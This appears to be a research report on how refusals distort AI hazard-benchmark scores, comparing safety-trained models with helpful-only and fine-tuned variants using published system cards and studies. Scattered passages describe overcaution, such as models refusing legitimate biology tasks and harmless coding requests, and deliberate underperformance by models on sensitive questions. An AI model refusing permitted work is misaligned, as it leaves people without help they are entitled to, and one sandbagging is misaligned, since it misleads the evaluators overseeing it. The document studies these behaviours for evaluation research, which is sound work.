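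The variant that lost nothing still gets 55% of the shared questions right, and the whole 16-point gap comes from its 32 correct answers on new questions. It gets only 42% of the new questions right, so they were harder for this variant. The formula applies the average accuracy of 52.5% to all 76 newly attempted questions, which would give 40 correct answers, and counts the shortfall of 8 as a fall in accuracy.

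The variant could have lost ten correct answers on the shared questions and gained ten others without changing its total, so the evaluator should check whether the same 66 are correct. Vague answers or deliberate underperformance on the most sensitive topics could also explain the lower accuracy on the new questions. Some of the difference could be luck, since a 13-point gap between sets of 120 and 76 questions is not far beyond what chance can produce. Scores from unrelated models on the same 76 questions would help show whether those questions are harder.

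This comparison requires results for individual questions, which developers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should do so by default, where law and ethics allow, because total scores hide many of the faults that make a benchmark invalid. Publishing hazardous questions and answers would be dangerous, but a developer could make the comparison possible by publishing only the question numbers and whether each model refused, answered correctly or answered incorrectly.

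### Which questions models refuse

Accuracy when attempted is subject to selection bias because it covers only the questions a model answered, and models don't refuse questions at random. In the invented example the refused questions were harder, but real results don't support a general rule about their difficulty.

On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused were from the preclinical part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. The refused questions were not especially difficult. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 got only 36 of those 258 wrong, so the other three must all have correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 it refused. On a harder set of specialist exam questions, the other models all answered correctly on just 13% of the questions Fable 5 missed.

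Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested whether the WMDP questions that models refuse differ in difficulty from the rest. They removed the answer options, asked two small open-weight models each question 8 or 10 times, and counted the refusals. They then gave the models the original multiple-choice versions, which the models almost never refused. Accuracy was about the same on questions the models had often refused in open-ended form as on those they had never refused. The refused questions were therefore not harder for these two models, though larger models could differ.

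The questions a model refuses are not reliably the most hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed biological hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often than the fictional ones. The legitimate tasks contained more terms that a filter would flag, so the researchers think wording triggered most refusals.

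An attempt rate also depends on the mix of questions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that a single tendency to refuse did not explain the results. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text predicted them better. A safety-trained model could therefore have quite different attempt rates on two hazard benchmarks, so evaluators should report the rate separately for each type of question.

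Selection also affects comparisons between unrelated models. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models once they exclude its refusals, but they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the others' accuracy on all questions. A fair comparison would score every model on the same 1,051 MedQA questions. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, then answered 104 of those under a different prompt. Its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of the 104, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the whole benchmark. Here Okonkwo and colleagues do warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected subset, so accuracy on them is weak evidence about the rest.

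### What the safety-trained model could have scored

An evaluator who doesn't know why a model refused particular questions can still calculate the lowest and highest scores it could have got by answering them. The safety-trained model in the example got 66 of 200 questions right and refused 80. If it had answered those 80, its score would have been between 33%, with all of them wrong, and 73%, with all of them right (146 out of 200).

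The lower bound is a·p and the upper bound is a·p + (1 − a). The distance between them is the refusal rate, which is 40 points for the safety-trained model. The variant refused only 4 questions, so its bounds are 49% and 51%. Because these lie well inside the safety-trained model's range, the totals can't show which model would score higher if both answered every question.

Narrowing the range takes an assumption about the refused questions:

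| Assumption about the 80 refused questions | Safety-trained model's score without refusals |
|---|---|
| None, apart from the limits of 0 and 80 correct | 33% to 73% |
| It would do no better than random guessing | About 43% |
| It would do as well as on the questions it attempted | 55% |
| It would do as well as the variant | 49% to 51% |

The last row leaves a small range because the variant also refused four of the questions. This row assumes that the two models know the same things, which is the most natural assumption if the variant passed its checks and matched the safety-trained model on the shared questions. However, an evaluator who makes this assumption can't use the result as evidence for it.

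For Fable 5 on MedQA, the bounds are 79.7% and 97.2%. Even the upper bound is only slightly above the best other model's score.

### Reading the answer from option probabilities

An evaluator can avoid most refusals on multiple-choice questions by not asking for a written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the evaluator can record the most probable option letter at the point where the answer should appear. If the evaluator considers only the option letters, the attempt rate is always 100%. Epifantsev and colleagues considered all tokens and counted a refusal whenever the most probable one wasn't an option letter, but they still found almost no refusals.

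This is useful for a knowledge benchmark because it replaces the wide bounds with a measured score. The model may know the answer to a question it would otherwise refuse, so a forced letter isn't necessarily a random guess. However, Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores mainly measure knowledge and do not show whether a model would refuse the same question in ordinary use.

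The multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee this result. MedQA is also multiple-choice, but Okonkwo and colleagues let Fable 5 write a reply before giving its answer letter, and it refused 17.4% of the questions. Evaluators therefore need to report both the question format and how they obtained the answer.

The most probable letter may also differ from the answer the model would write. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the small chat version of Llama 2. Its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by written answer and 34.9% when scored by first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) found first-token scores unreliable, especially on sensitive topics, and recommended reading the written answer when the disagreement rate is unknown. These were early chat models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

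The risk for a refusal gap is that the most probable letter differs from the written choice more often in one model than in the other. The safety-trained model might lose marks because its most probable letter is a poor measure of its knowledge, while the helpful-only variant does not. The evaluator can check this by comparing each model's most probable letter with its written choice on questions that both models answer in writing.

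### Coding refusals and partial answers

The identity assumes that every response is either an attempt or a refusal. Many responses to open-ended questions are neither, so graders who classify them differently can get different values of a and p from the same transcripts.

Suppose that 20 of the safety-trained model's 120 attempts were vague answers that the graders marked wrong. If the graders had coded these as refusals instead, the model's score would still be 33%, but its attempt rate would fall to 50% and its accuracy when attempted would rise to 66%. Kitagawa's formula would attribute about +28 points of the gap to differences in attempt rate and −12 to differences in accuracy, instead of +20 and −4.

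Graders can also give refusals unintended credit. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, audited 192 refusals that AI graders had scored on a scale whose lowest mark, 1, covered both refusals and answers that missed the point. Most refusals scored about 1, but 9.4% scored 2 or more, often because they recited related facts. The most lenient grader gave refusals an average of 1.41 and the strictest gave 1.14. On a hazard benchmark, a refusal full of background information could similarly earn marks, which would make the refusal gap too small.

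The way to avoid this is to code whether the model attempted the question before judging whether the answer is correct. The codes need to cover at least these cases:

| Response | Code | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and gives only background or a safe alternative | Refusal | None |
| Gives a warning, then answers in full | Attempt | Against the answer key |
| Answers some parts and openly withholds others | Partial refusal | Supplied parts only, with a count of the parts withheld |
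| Answers more vaguely than the question asked, without saying why | Attempt, possibly watered down | Against the answer key |
| Says that it doesn't know or lacks necessary information | Abstention | None |
| Returns nothing because an outside filter stopped it | Filter block | None |
| Breaks off because of a technical fault | Error | Run the question again |

When the marking scheme divides an answer into parts, the evaluator can apply the identity to the parts. If an answer needs ten equally weighted details and the model gives four correctly, gets one wrong and openly withholds five, it has attempted half of them with 80% accuracy, so its score is 40%. Coding the whole response as an attempt would give the same score but make the model look 40% accurate.

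Watered-down answers are harder to classify because graders can't tell whether the model left out a detail deliberately or didn't know it. If the helpful-only variant regularly supplies the missing details, the omissions are more likely deliberate. The evaluator should calculate a and p twice, counting the doubtful answers first as attempts and then as refusals, and report both results.

Filter blocks need their own code because they give no information about the model's trained refusals. In the study by Wintermute and colleagues, the provider's filters stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A filter can also hide a partial answer. On the text questions of MedXpertQA, the specialist exam benchmark, 39 of Fable 5's 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked.

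In tasks with many steps, an agent may refuse at one point and carry on later, so evaluators also have to decide when a refusal counts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses different rules for two cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, it counts a refusal only if the run failed. On BOTS v1, it counts any refusal in the transcript, so a run counted as a refusal can still earn points from a later or repeated attempt. This means g can be above zero on BOTS even though nobody decided to reward refusals. The Cybench rule fits the identity better because runs counted as refusals earn nothing.

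### Coverage, precision and accuracy in LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024, already measures separately how often a model answers and how often its answers are right. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) uses these measures on LitQA2, the part of LAB-Bench about findings in scientific papers. Coverage (a) is the share of questions the model answers, precision (p) is the share of those answers that are correct, and accuracy (S) is the share of all questions it answers correctly. With g set to zero, accuracy is coverage multiplied by precision.

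The distinction matters most when a system often declines to answer. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), the PaperQA system had a precision of 76.5% on LitQA2 but an accuracy of 36.7%, so it must have answered about 48% of the questions. Its precision describes only those questions, and it might have done much worse on the others if it had answered them.

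LitQA2 lets a model choose "insufficient information", which the 2024 study graded as unsure. A hazard benchmark that borrowed this scheme would need to count such answers separately from refusals. Otherwise, low coverage could reflect either uncertainty or refusal. A safety-trained model might also choose the option as a way to refuse.

The benchmark's successor, *LABBench2*, consists mostly of open-response questions. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) compare models by accuracy and report drops of 26% to 46% from the original benchmark, which they attribute to more realistic tasks. A model can more easily refuse or partly answer an open-response question than a multiple-choice one, so an evaluator who uses open-response questions to compare a safety-trained model with a helpful-only variant should report coverage and precision alongside accuracy.

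## What the gap between safety-trained and helpful-only models shows about a benchmark

Once a helpful-only variant has passed its checks, a large refusal gap means that the scores of released models depend partly on how often they refuse to answer. A gap near zero means that refusals hardly affect the scores, but it doesn't prove that the questions measure hazard. Developers seldom publish both scores for the same questions, and one of the most complete sets of paired scores is almost two years old.

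### The o1 results

OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) compared the released model with an unreleased version that had no refusal training. The two did about equally well on tests of how to fix faulty laboratory work.

One of these tests is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA with 108 questions. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks for a correction. The released o1 scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o, an older model, and the helpful-only o1 scored 6 points higher. On BioLP-Bench, which has a similar format, both versions of o1 scored 33–34%, a little below the experts' average of 38.4%.

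| Test | Released o1 | Helpful-only o1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 8 points above GPT-4o | 6 points above GPT-4o |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | 33–34% | 33–34% |
| Radiological and nuclear expert knowledge, multiple choice | 70% | About the same |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Refused some stages, so no overall score | Beat expert answers on accuracy in 75% of comparisons |
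| Political persuasion, short messages | Refused, so no score | 47.1% win rate, slightly less persuasive than GPT-4o |

The two-point difference on ProtocolQA is about two questions and could easily be chance. The version that refuses scored higher, which is the opposite of what refusals would cause. The difference was similar in size on a set of machine learning competitions, which neither version had any obvious reason to refuse. The helpful-only o1 won at least a bronze medal in about 27% of those competitions, and the released o1 in about 24%. With so few questions on ProtocolQA, even a true refusal gap of five points would be hard to detect.

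The result was very different on the long-form questions, which ask explicitly about five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens. Forty-six biology experts compared models' answers with those of human experts, and preferred the helpful-only o1's answers in 75% of comparisons for accuracy and 80% for how easy the procedure was to carry out. OpenAI didn't give overall figures for the released versions because they consistently refused to answer questions about certain stages.

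Leaving out a score that consists largely of refusals is reasonable when estimating the worst a model could do, but it removes the pair of scores most useful for checking the benchmark. The published pairs for ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench hardly differ, while no refusal gap has been published for the test on which the safety-trained and helpful-only versions clearly behaved differently. Readers could have calculated that gap from results for each stage.

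The direction of a gap can depend on the measure, as it does in MakeMePay, a game where one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over money. The released o1 obtained a payment in 27% of conversations, 3 points more than the helpful-only version, but it took 4% of the available money, 1 point less. For the related models o1-preview and o1-mini, mitigations significantly reduced both figures. An evaluator who picked the measure after seeing the o1 results could report a small gap in either direction.

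### A 100-point gap that refusals can't explain

OpenAI also tested whether models could use software tools to carry out practical tasks. One task was to find a virus's published genome in a public database and report the beginning of the sequence. The released o1-preview succeeded every time, while the helpful-only version never did.

| Model and tools | Released | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, OpenAI's setup | 100% | 0% |
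| o1, OpenAI's setup | 83% | 83% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI's setup | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview, browser software from Ranger | 0% | No result given |
| o1, browser software from Ranger | 17% | No result given |

Refusals would have lowered the released model's score, so they can't explain why the helpful-only version scored zero. The helpful-only version may have come from a different checkpoint that was worse at using the tools, or its runs may have gone wrong. OpenAI offers no explanation. A problem with tools is plausible given the results with Ranger's software, which lets a model work through a web browser. Changing the tools lowered the released o1-preview's score from 100% to 0%, with no change in its safety training.

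OpenAI describes these figures as success rates over ten runs, but they all come from a single task. If a model can't get past the first step, for instance because it misreads the database's search page, it will fail all ten times for the same reason. Repeating a task shows how consistent a model is on it, but not whether the difference would hold on other tasks. Ten pass-or-fail runs also can't give 83% or 17%, so OpenAI may have counted fewer runs for some models.

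If this had been the only task in a benchmark, the refusal gap would have been minus 100 points. An evaluator who averaged the task with others would have got a smaller, more believable gap, and might never have looked for the fault.

### Knowledge and compliance measured on separate questions

The o1 card covers one family of private models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared original and modified versions of two families with public weights, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Measuring this directly would have required realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be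 a serious security risk.

They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately. They tested knowledge with WMDP's proxy questions on biology. To test willingness, they generated 283 explicit threat questions about biological weapons and had an automated grader judge whether each model complied. They also wrote 312 questions about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards changed accuracy little, but it raised compliance with the threat questions from below 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% in the modified versions.

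Accuracy is stable partly because Dombrowski and colleagues read the answers from option probabilities, which refusals can't lower. The result is still good evidence that preparing the variants didn't damage their ability to recognise right answers.

Multiple-choice accuracy also did not reveal that some variants gave worse written answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions, an AI judge rated the fine-tuned variants' written answers 10 to 30 points below those of the original models, with smaller losses in larger models. Variants prepared in another way wrote about as well as the originals. A similar loss on an open-ended hazard benchmark would shrink the refusal gap. Laboratory planning is very different from trivia, so the size of the loss might be quite different there.

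To estimate effective dangerous capability, the study multiplies accuracy by compliance:

E = compliance on threat questions × accuracy on proxy questions

For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% raises E from about 0.04 to 0.81. For a model with 55% accuracy, the same change raises it from about 0.03 to 0.52. E rises more for the larger model because it answers more questions correctly when it doesn't refuse. This larger increase is the main pattern that Dombrowski and colleagues report.

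Guessing inflates the scores of weaker models. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 25% right, so at 95% compliance it would have an E of 0.24. The evaluator can correct for this by rescaling accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. An accuracy of 55% then becomes 40%, and 85% becomes 80%. At 95% compliance, the two values of E become 0.38 and 0.76, so the larger model scores twice as high as the smaller one instead of about one and a half times as high.

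A more serious flaw is that the two factors come from different questions, so their product isn't a real score. If a model could answer half of a set of threat questions and complied with half, the product would be 25%. But if it complied only with questions it couldn't answer, it would give no correct answers at all, and if it complied only with those it could answer, it would get 50% right. In general:

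share answered correctly = compliance × knowledge + covariance

The covariance is positive if the model tends to comply with the questions it knows most about, and negative if it tends to refuse them. Calculating it requires measuring compliance and knowledge on the same questions.

This error matters most for models with intermediate compliance, which refuse some threat questions and answer many others. At 95% compliance and 85% knowledge, the true share must lie between 80% and 85%, so the product of 81% must be close. At 5% compliance, the true share can't exceed 5%. Llama 3.3 70B may be an intermediate case, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that it complied much more than the other original models.

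These limits assume that knowledge of the proxy questions carries over to the threat questions. It may not, because recognising a correct option is easier than writing a procedure from scratch. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. The product is therefore a reasonable warning that a model's refusals are hiding some ability to answer, but a poor estimate of how many threat questions it could answer correctly.

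### The same chemistry questions, reworded

Bowen and colleagues came closer to measuring knowledge and willingness on the same material. For their chemistry test, they had GPT-4o rewrite the roughly 400 multiple-choice questions in WMDP as open-ended requests that sounded more like real attempts to cause harm. They kept only the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether four released models complied.

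| Released model | Accuracy on about 400 multiple-choice questions | Compliance with 39 open requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with several times as many of the open requests. If a benchmark consisted of such requests and marked refusals wrong, GPT-4o would probably score much higher, mostly because it was more willing to answer. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that it knew much more chemistry.

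The other three models complied with only four to six of the 39 requests each, so the test can't show which of them refuses most. GPT-4o wrote the questions it later answered, and it may be less likely to refuse requests in its own phrasing.

Nobody outside the companies had helpful-only versions of these models, so Bowen and colleagues used the released models' multiple-choice accuracy as a lower bound on what such versions could do. This is a fair substitute when a model almost never refuses the questions, but it isn't a known-groups comparison, because no model in it is known to be less prone to refusal than another. Their Llama 3 results do include both safety-trained and helpful-only versions. Refusals fell sharply in the helpful-only versions while multiple-choice accuracy held up, which agrees with the later study by Dombrowski and colleagues.

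The experiment comes close to measuring a refusal gap but does not measure one. The multiple-choice questions had correct answers to score against, but the models refused almost none of them. The models refused many of the open requests, but the grader judged only whether they complied, not whether the chemistry was right. Experts could have supplied the missing scores by marking both versions' answers to the 39 requests, though someone would then have had to write and protect an answer key for dangerous questions.

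### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two models that have the same weights and differ only in the classifiers that block high-risk work. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of the classifiers, not the effect of safety training, which both models have. Anthropic prepared a separate helpful-only version for tests on which refusals would lower the score.

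Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It asks models to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and awards up to 16 points for progress on each. Because flagged requests usually go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to that model on cyber tasks and didn't report separate scores for Fable 5.

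Subtracting Opus 4.8's score from Mythos 5's gives a rough estimate of the gap that the safeguards create on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5, cyber safeguards off | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known vulnerabilities | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
| OSS-Fuzz, reaching a more serious level of exploit | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
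| ExploitBench, share of available points | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| Firefox 147, complete working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

The estimated gap ranges from about 6 to 80 points, although Anthropic says that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests. The gap varies with how well Opus 4.8, the model that takes over, does on each test. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities, so the switch lowers the score by only a few points, but it rarely completes a working exploit in the Firefox test. An evaluator who saw only the CyberGym scores might think the safeguards were barely active.

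The released model's score also depends on where someone runs the test. Anthropic's main API blocks flagged requests by default instead of passing them to another model. On ExploitBench, the safeguards triggered after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A run that ended there would keep only the points already earned, which could be far fewer than Opus 4.8 would get.

Anthropic ran its automated tests on known biological weapons with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, because the model was prone to underperform on some of them by refusing. Most of its tests on novel biological weapons didn't have that problem, so it used the final version. Anthropic says in a footnote that it didn't compare the two versions directly, but expected their relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

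Testing only the helpful-only version makes sense for estimating risk, but it doesn't allow the refusal gap to be measured. On a virology test with images, for example, the helpful-only version scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221, but there is no score for the safety-trained model on the same questions. Anthropic's choice of version implies that it expected a gap on some of the tests, but an outsider can't tell how large it would have been.

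The helpful-only version also showed some reluctance. Anthropic had an AI grader look for refusals and deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. A researcher then read the nine most suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. In two others, it said it wouldn't try very hard at a sensitive part of the task. Anthropic doubts that this affected the results much, and these eight transcripts are a small share of the 1,700.

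Differences in answer length can create a gap even when neither model refuses. On one long virology task, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth credit under the marking scheme, not to a loss of dangerous capability. If safety training made a model's answers shorter, the released version would score lower than its helpful-only counterpart under the same scheme, even if it answered every question.

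Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards and a helpful-only version for some tests. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appears saturated, with models already scoring near the maximum. Saturation is also a problem for refusal gaps, because when every helpful-only model scores near the top, large differences between released models can come only from their safeguards. The benchmark then no longer distinguishes the models' capabilities.

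The safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra got similar scores in OpenAI's tests, as o1's versions did on laboratory questions. None of those tasks openly asks for help with anything harmful.

### How to read a refusal gap

The readings below assume that the variant passed its checks and that the two models had the same tools.

| Result | Most likely reading | What remains unknown |
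|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only version is well ahead, mostly on questions the released model refused | Released models' scores partly measure willingness | Whether correct answers would help anyone cause harm |
| Scores are about equal and neither model refuses | Refusals don't distort the score | Whether the benchmark measures hazard, and whether the model has working safeguards |
| Scores are about equal although the released model refuses often | The scoring gives credit for refusals, or the variant can't answer those questions either | Which of these is true, until the evaluator compares individual questions |
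| The helpful-only version is ahead although neither model refuses | The released model gives vaguer or shorter answers, or underperforms | Whether it withholds the missing details or doesn't know them |
| The released model is ahead | Chance, or a loss of ability that the checks missed | Whether the variant is sound enough to use |
| The released model hands blocked requests to another model | The gap mostly measures the difference between those two models | How the released model would have scored without the handover |

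A large gap is a reason not to use scores on that benchmark to rank released models by knowledge. The evaluator needs helpful-only scores for every model in the ranking, or at least how often each model attempts a question and how accurate it is when it does. Correcting the scores of only some models would make the ranking worse, because those models would rise simply from having their refusals removed.

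A gap near zero rules out refusals as a source of error. The near-identical scores on BioLP-Bench mean that someone can use the released o1's score to estimate what the helpful-only version knows. They don't show that a model with a higher score would be more useful to an attacker, since a medieval history quiz and most arithmetic tests would also have no refusal gap.

A gap near zero can count against a benchmark that claims to measure the help available to a malicious user. In conversations with nuclear experts, the released o1 refused every prompt that the experts had rated as medium or high risk. Yet it scored about the same as the helpful-only version on the multiple-choice questions about radiological and nuclear topics. Those questions may still be a good test of nuclear knowledge, but they fail the known-groups comparison as a measure of help, because the two models would respond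 to a malicious user very differently.

A large gap doesn't show that a model is hazardous either. The released o1 refused the political persuasion test completely, so counting refusals as failures would have produced the largest possible gap for that variant. Yet people found the helpful-only o1 slightly less persuasive than GPT-4o, which was already publicly available. The refusals reflected OpenAI's policy on political content and were little evidence of how much o1 would have helped a propagandist beyond the tools they already had.

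### Whether refusals show that a question is dangerous

A large gap between safety-trained and helpful-only models may not show that a benchmark is valid, because safety-trained models may be responding to how the questions sound. Rewording a question may turn a refusal into an answer without making the information any safer. The argument for treating the gap as evidence of validity is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the questions these models refuse must be dangerous.

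The shortcut has some support. On OpenAI's standard refusal test, o1 avoided unsafe answers to practically all the harmful requests and still complied with 93% of the harmless ones, so models can clearly distinguish between obvious cases. The nuclear conversations seem to be better evidence because human experts judged the risk, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the released o1 refused the prompts the experts rated low risk. If it refused most of those too, it was reacting to the subject rather than the level of danger.

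Bowen and colleagues' chemistry test supports the view that refusals depend on wording. Models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, but three of the four refused most of the open requests written from them. The open requests sounded more threatening, but they also lacked answer options, and the classifier had selected the 39 that looked most dangerous, so the test can't isolate the effect of wording. Epifantsev and colleagues made a smaller change, removing the answer options from WMDP questions, and also found that models refused questions they would answer in multiple-choice form. Presentation therefore affects refusals even when the knowledge needed is the same.

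Models also refuse clearly harmless requests. The released o1-preview often refused to write a replacement for OpenAI's API, which lowered its score on tests of autonomy. When OpenAI gave models harmless requests that combined text and images, GPT-4o complied with 48% and o1 with 96%. The requests were equally harmless for both, so the difference must come from the models and their training. In the study by Wintermute and colleagues, models refused legitimate biology tasks more often than fictional ones with a concealed hazard.

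A developer can also change what it blocks. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic presents as a departure from Fable 5's safeguards three months earlier. These searches had not become less useful to attackers in the meantime. A benchmark made up of them could show a large gap with Fable 5 and almost none with Fable 5.1, even if its questions stayed the same.

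The evidence suggests that wording and policy drive many refusals, but wording can also indicate danger. Someone who says they want to hurt people is more likely to intend harm than someone who asks a textbook question about the same chemical, so it is sensible to refuse the first person even if the answer is easy to find in a library. Refusals are therefore a rough sign of how malicious a request appears, whereas a hazard benchmark needs to measure how much a correct answer would help someone cause harm.

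An evaluator could separate the two with a fairly simple experiment. Experts would first rate a set of questions by how much a correct answer would help someone cause harm, without seeing any model's response. The evaluator would then write two versions of each question in the same answer format, one in neutral language and one with an openly harmful purpose, and count refusals in each of the four groups (high or low hazard, with neutral or harmful wording).

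| | Neutral wording | Openly harmful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer would help little | Few refusals on either view | Many refusals if wording matters |
| Answer would help a lot | Many refusals if danger matters | Many refusals on either view |

A model's refusals are some evidence of hazard if it mainly refuses dangerous questions in neutral language rather than harmless questions in threatening language. If it mainly refuses the harmless ones, a large refusal gap shows that the benchmark's questions sound alarming, and only the experts' ratings can show whether the answers would be dangerous.

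## Preparing a domain-fine-tuned variant and checking what it learned

The other known-groups comparison uses a domain-fine-tuned variant. A higher benchmark score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the variant learned the material, because fine-tuning changes several things besides knowledge.

### What further training changes

Practice with a question format can raise scores on its own. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned base models from before November 2023 on questions from other multiple-choice tests. This raised their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by an estimated 8.6 points. On a mathematics benchmark, practice with other mathematics problems raised scores by 22.3 points. When the researchers gave the practised and unpractised models the same further training, both differences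 shrank to 0.6 points.

The models may also have learned facts from the practice questions, but a second experiment suggests that the improvement came from practice with the format. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones when the researchers scored each model by which answer text it assigned the highest probability. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Fine-tuning could easily raise a model's score on a hazard benchmark by several points in the same way, without teaching it any biology.

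Training can also teach a model to use its tools better. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Qwen3 model on WMDP's biology questions with a simulated search tool. Its accuracy rose, which they attribute to more effective searching. Training can also change a model's effort. The model may write more reasoning before it answers, include the small details that earn marks, or stop underperforming on purpose.

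Better access to facts the model already held is the hardest change to distinguish from learning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. A few hours of fine-tuning may do little more than make that knowledge easier to retrieve. A fall in scores is similarly ambiguous. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites research in which apparent forgetting after fine-tuning was often a change in how the model responded rather than a loss of ability.

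### Choosing the material and the method

No choice of training removes all these alternatives, but some make the result easier to interpret.

| Choice | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts, such as papers | Ruling out practice with the benchmark's format | Getting the model to use the facts when it answers questions |
| Question-and-answer pairs | Listing exactly which facts the model was taught | Ruling out practice, and keeping the pairs unlike the benchmark |
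| Supervised training | Knowing what the model saw, whatever it was inclined to write | Keeping its general behaviour unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning | Improving performance on long tasks | Telling new knowledge from better use of old knowledge |
| Search tools available | Estimating what a user with internet access could get | Telling knowledge from skill at searching |
| No search tools | Attributing answers to the model itself | Estimating the help a real user would get |
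| A small amount of data | Showing that a large gain must be mostly recovered ability | Teaching enough to expect a higher score |
| A large amount of data | Teaching facts the model has never met | Screening for overlap and avoiding side effects |

In supervised training, the model learns to imitate examples that the evaluator supplies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Supervised training is the more natural way to teach facts, because a model can't easily discover an arbitrary fact, such as a catalogue number, by trying answers until one is rewarded. However, *InstructReplay* cites findings that updates based on a model's own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, cause less forgetting than training on outside examples.

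For a benchmark of knowledge, the clearest design is probably to train the model on source texts with supervised learning, then test it without search tools. This design may also be the most likely to fail, since *InstructReplay* cites a study in which giving models documents to consult worked better than training them on text. Adding some question-and-answer pairs would help, as long as the evaluator gives the matched control the same amount of practice answering questions. A benchmark of how much a model helps malicious users may justify reinforcement learning with search, as in OpenAI's setup for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

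### Why refusals have to go first

Training on harmless material can make a model refuse less. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models became easier to provoke into harmful answers after training on mathematics, on the sentiment of film reviews and on code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened safety.

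Suppose a safety-trained model attempts 60% of the questions on a hazard benchmark and gets 55% of those right, so it scores 33%. If training on an ordinary cell biology textbook raised its attempt rate to 80% but taught it nothing, its score would rise to 44%. An evaluator who compared only the total scores would mistake the 11-point gain for learning.

The effect can also go the other way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Medical training made UltraMedical consistently safer and made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, while its effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for the change in willingness.

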